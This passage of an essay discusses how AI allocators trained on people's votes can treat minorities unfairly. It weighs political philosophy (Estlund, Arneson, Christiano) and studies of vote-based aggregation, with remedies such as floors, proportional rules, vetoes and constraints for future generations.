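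Estlund's own argument starts from the premise that anyone with power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. No group can justify ruling by claiming to know best, since some people will reasonably doubt it. A coin toss favours nobody but makes no use of what people know. For Estlund, democracy has authority because it also favours nobody in advance, and people can publicly recognise that it tends to produce just decisions. The same reasoning seems to count against letting an AI choose the target, because even an excellent record of predicting harvests wouldn't show that it knows how to share them.

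Arneson (2019) argues in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that only results justify a procedure. In his example, five strangers are roped together on a dangerous mountain, and the two novices demand an equal vote on the route with the three experienced climbers. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to a say that makes decisions worse and endangers others. He thinks this is true even if the worst danger is a few broken bones.

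The example is convincing because all five want to get down safely and disagree only about how. If the climbers wanted to go on to the summit and the novices wanted to go home, experience wouldn't settle whose aim should win. Arneson could reply that some people are better judges of aims too, but people who disagree about whether to pursue total payoff or equality would also disagree about which past choices turned out well. They would then have no agreed record of success to show who judges better.

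Arneson is more persuasive about the limits of voting. He imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which a stable Protestant majority passes laws subordinating Catholics, although every Catholic can vote. Christiano agrees that a vote loses its authority when one group almost never gets its way, because that group then lacks the influence an equal say was supposed to provide. They disagree about why votes matter, but both would limit what a majority can do.

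### When the better-off are the majority

Koster and colleagues accept that training an AI on votes could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as poorer people outnumber richer people in real income distributions. But the better-off are often the majority in other decisions, such as how to allocate donor livers, where most voters don't need a transplant.

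Suppose three players in the common-fund game start each round with 10 coins and the fourth starts with 2. If they all contribute everything, the fund grows to 51.2 coins. We can work out what an allocator would do if it earned a reward for each vote, as DeepMind's did, and if people voted by the formula used in its training. Assume that the rich players always contribute everything and that the poor player does so only for a return of more than 2 coins.

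| Rival rule | Rival pays each rich player | Rival pays the poor player | Allocator's best payout to the poor player | Expected votes out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian | 12.8 | 12.8 | Just over 2 | 2.98 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | About 3.6 | 2.30 |

How the allocator treats the poor player depends on which rival rule the researchers picked. When the rival is the liberal egalitarian rule, the allocator wins the three rich players' votes by taking nearly everything that rule would have given the poor player. The libertarian rule gives the poor player little that the allocator could take, and a few tenths of a coin are enough to win that player's vote.

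In DeepMind's games, a neglected rich player could hurt everyone by contributing nothing. Here, the poor player can withhold only 2 of the group's 32 coins. Treating all four seats alike, as DeepMind's network did, wouldn't help that player either, because the allocator can still see who has 2 coins.

### Floors, turns and vetoes

In their preprint, Koster and colleagues mention that designers could add "hard or soft constraints" to protect particular groups, without recommending or rejecting the idea. A hard constraint works like the floor in the five-person example, while a soft one only adds a penalty for falling short.

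Guaranteeing the poor player 5 coins would lower the allocator's expected votes against the liberal egalitarian rule only from 2.98 to 2.92, but guaranteeing 10 coins would lower them to 2.36. If the penalty for breaking the guarantee were half a vote, the allocator would respect the first guarantee and break the second. A soft constraint therefore fails when protecting the minority would lose more votes than the penalty, which may be when the minority most needs protection.

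*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and illustrates them with people's preferences about kidneys and food donations. Such limits can be consistent with democracy. Christiano argues that basic rights and an economic minimum rest on the same visible equality as the vote, so a majority that violates them undermines its own authority. His argument supports only a minimum, and people can still disagree about how many coins that is.

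Another remedy is to follow minorities' wishes some of the time. DeepMind's elections used a lottery, so even a rule with one vote out of four could govern the last game. An allocator that makes many decisions could instead follow each group's wishes in proportion to its size.

Suppose 60% of people want a charity to favour nearby food pantries and 40% want it to favour distant ones. If the charity counts these preferences as +1 and −1 and averages them, it gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of nearby pantries. The nearer pantry then wins every comparison, and the minority gets nothing. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging directions instead. Each person's weights form an arrow, and the two groups' arrows point 180° apart. The average direction lies 40% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, which puts it 72° from the first and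 108° from the second. If the pantries' features are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows give the same result in a fraction 1 − angle/180° of comparisons. The majority therefore agrees with 60% of the results and the minority with 40%.

However, an arrow at 72° gives nearness a weight of only 0.31 and another factor a weight of 0.95. That factor might be the time since a pantry's last donation, which neither group asked the charity to consider. In this extreme case, the method works much like a lottery. It also counts every comparison equally, so a minority could win its share of trivial decisions and lose the important ones. The problem may be uncommon in practice. In three sets of real preferences, one of them about food donations, Baharav and colleagues found that people agreed enough for every method they tested to be proportional. The methods differed when the researchers selected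 voters who disagreed more.

Christiano suggests giving a persistent minority partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted. Partial autonomy lets a group control the decisions that matter most to it, which a fixed percentage of agreement doesn't guarantee.

A veto gives people the strongest protection, but only against changes. In the example above, the rich players can block a change from the libertarian rule to the liberal egalitarian one, and the poor player can block the reverse. When a group divides a fixed sum, every change leaves somebody with less, so giving everyone a veto preserves whatever division came first.

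Christiano and Estlund disagree about a similar problem in politics. Christiano objects that blocking a law because some people reasonably reject it imposes on those who reasonably want it. Estlund replies that passing a law coerces people, while failing to pass one doesn't coerce its supporters. That reply is less helpful for an allocator, which must give the money to someone under either rule. Vetoes make more sense for narrow matters, such as whether the allocator may read a person's bank records.

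### Allocations, rules or objectives?

People can vote on each allocation, on a rule that produces allocations, or on the objective that the rule should serve. Voting on each allocation gives them the most control, but they know what they would get, so they can easily vote to take from others. Majorities can also cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and few people would vote on a hundred food donations a day. Voting on a rule takes less effort, and the rule still applies when people's luck changes. But voters have to predict what the rule will do or, like DeepMind's players, try it first.

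Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a framework called Social Environment Design, in which people vote on the objective. Participants choose from a list of social welfare functions, such as the sum of everyone's utilities, a measure based on their product, or the lowest utility. An AI then looks for the policy that scores highest, within a limit on how far the new policy may depart from the starting one. People live under the new policy for a while, then vote again. The researchers built a small example in which simulated players pick apples, which never grow back in an area the players strip bare. The players vote on whether an AI that taxes and redistributes the apples should aim for productivity or equality.

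Voting on the objective would help people like the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, who rejected a useful tax because they misjudged how others would respond to it. The AI would predict those responses for them.

Voting on the target can also protect a minority. In the five-person example, a majority vote between policies picks X, which leaves two people with only 1 unit each. If the five people vote on the three objectives above instead, X cannot win, because none of the objectives ranks it first. Maximizing the sum or the product leads to policy Y, and maximizing the lowest payoff leads to Z. Persons 1 to 4 do better under Y than under Z, so Y wins by four votes to one.

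Voters may choose an objective for its attractive name without knowing what the formula does. The "productivity and equality" score, for example, gave no weight to the richest worker's extra coins. Designers could show voters what each objective would mean for people in different positions, but voters who recognise their own position may then go back to voting for their own payoff. Zhang and colleagues also let the formula that turns votes into an objective include the policymaker's own preferences. They suggest that these preferences could represent a moral standard, but the preferences could also be purely selfish.

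### Who sets up the vote?

Someone has to write the list of objectives. If the designer in the five-person example adds the median payoff, persons 1, 2 and 3 vote for that objective and policy X wins again, because its median of 6 is the highest of the four. Policy W, which won with a floor of 3, can't win from either list. The participants could vote on what to include, but they would need a list of possible lists, a voting rule and a decision about who may vote. Each of those could need another vote, and so on without end.

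The designer also has to decide who votes. DeepMind recruited its voters through crowdsourcing websites in the UK and the US. For language models, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled answers of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Tacchetti and colleagues mention choosing stakeholders carefully, or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias.

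A representative sample of the whole public may still be the wrong electorate. Christiano's argument for an equal say fits best where people have roughly equal stakes. A liver-allocation rule affects people with liver disease far more than most others, which is a reason to give patients a larger say. But patients disagree with each other too, and a rule that favours one patient can lead to another's death.

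Because of the regress, a vote can't be the only source of authority. At some point, a designer has to give reasons for the starting procedure, for example that it treats people as equals. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took a similar view in 2025. They argued that aligning an AI means treating people's claims fairly, and that its principles should come from a fair process that its designers can justify to the people it affects.

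Designers can make the initial choices matter less by letting participants add objectives to the list and change the voting rule later. They can also count the same ballots under several reasonable rules. If one objective wins under all of them, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the winner depends on the rule, the designers should say so instead of presenting one result as the will of the participants.

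### People who can't vote

Some of the people affected can't take part in the vote. Suppose the four players in the 2025 pool game know that this round is their last, and that four new players will inherit whatever is left. They get 50 coins each if they keep the whole pool of 200, but about 14 each if they return enough to refill it. All four might vote to keep everything, leaving the new players an empty pool. A unanimity rule doesn't prevent this, because the new players aren't there to object.

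Social Environment Design has the same weakness. Each round starts in the state where the last one ended, but the AI maximises its objective only for the current round. It could therefore deplete a fish stock before the next vote, even if everyone had voted for equality. Zhang and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future work.

Children are easier to include than future people because they can say what they want and adults can find out a good deal about what is good for them. An allocator can use both kinds of evidence even if children have no vote. Foreigners can also speak for themselves. Christiano thinks Canadians and Mexicans should have some say in what happens in the United States, for now mainly through negotiation between governments.

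Future people can't provide evidence or give consent. A living person could vote on their behalf, as pantry staff did in Pittsburgh for the people who ate the donated food, but nobody could check whether this proxy represented them well. It is also unclear how many votes the proxy should get. One vote for each future person might outweigh everyone alive, while a single vote for all of them would rarely change the result.

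A more promising approach is to constrain the allocator before anyone votes on the target. Designers could require it to leave the pool at least as full at the end of each voting period as it was at the start. But if the pool was already low, this rule would let it stay low. People alive today would still have to decide how full it should be, and they would benefit from setting the level too low.
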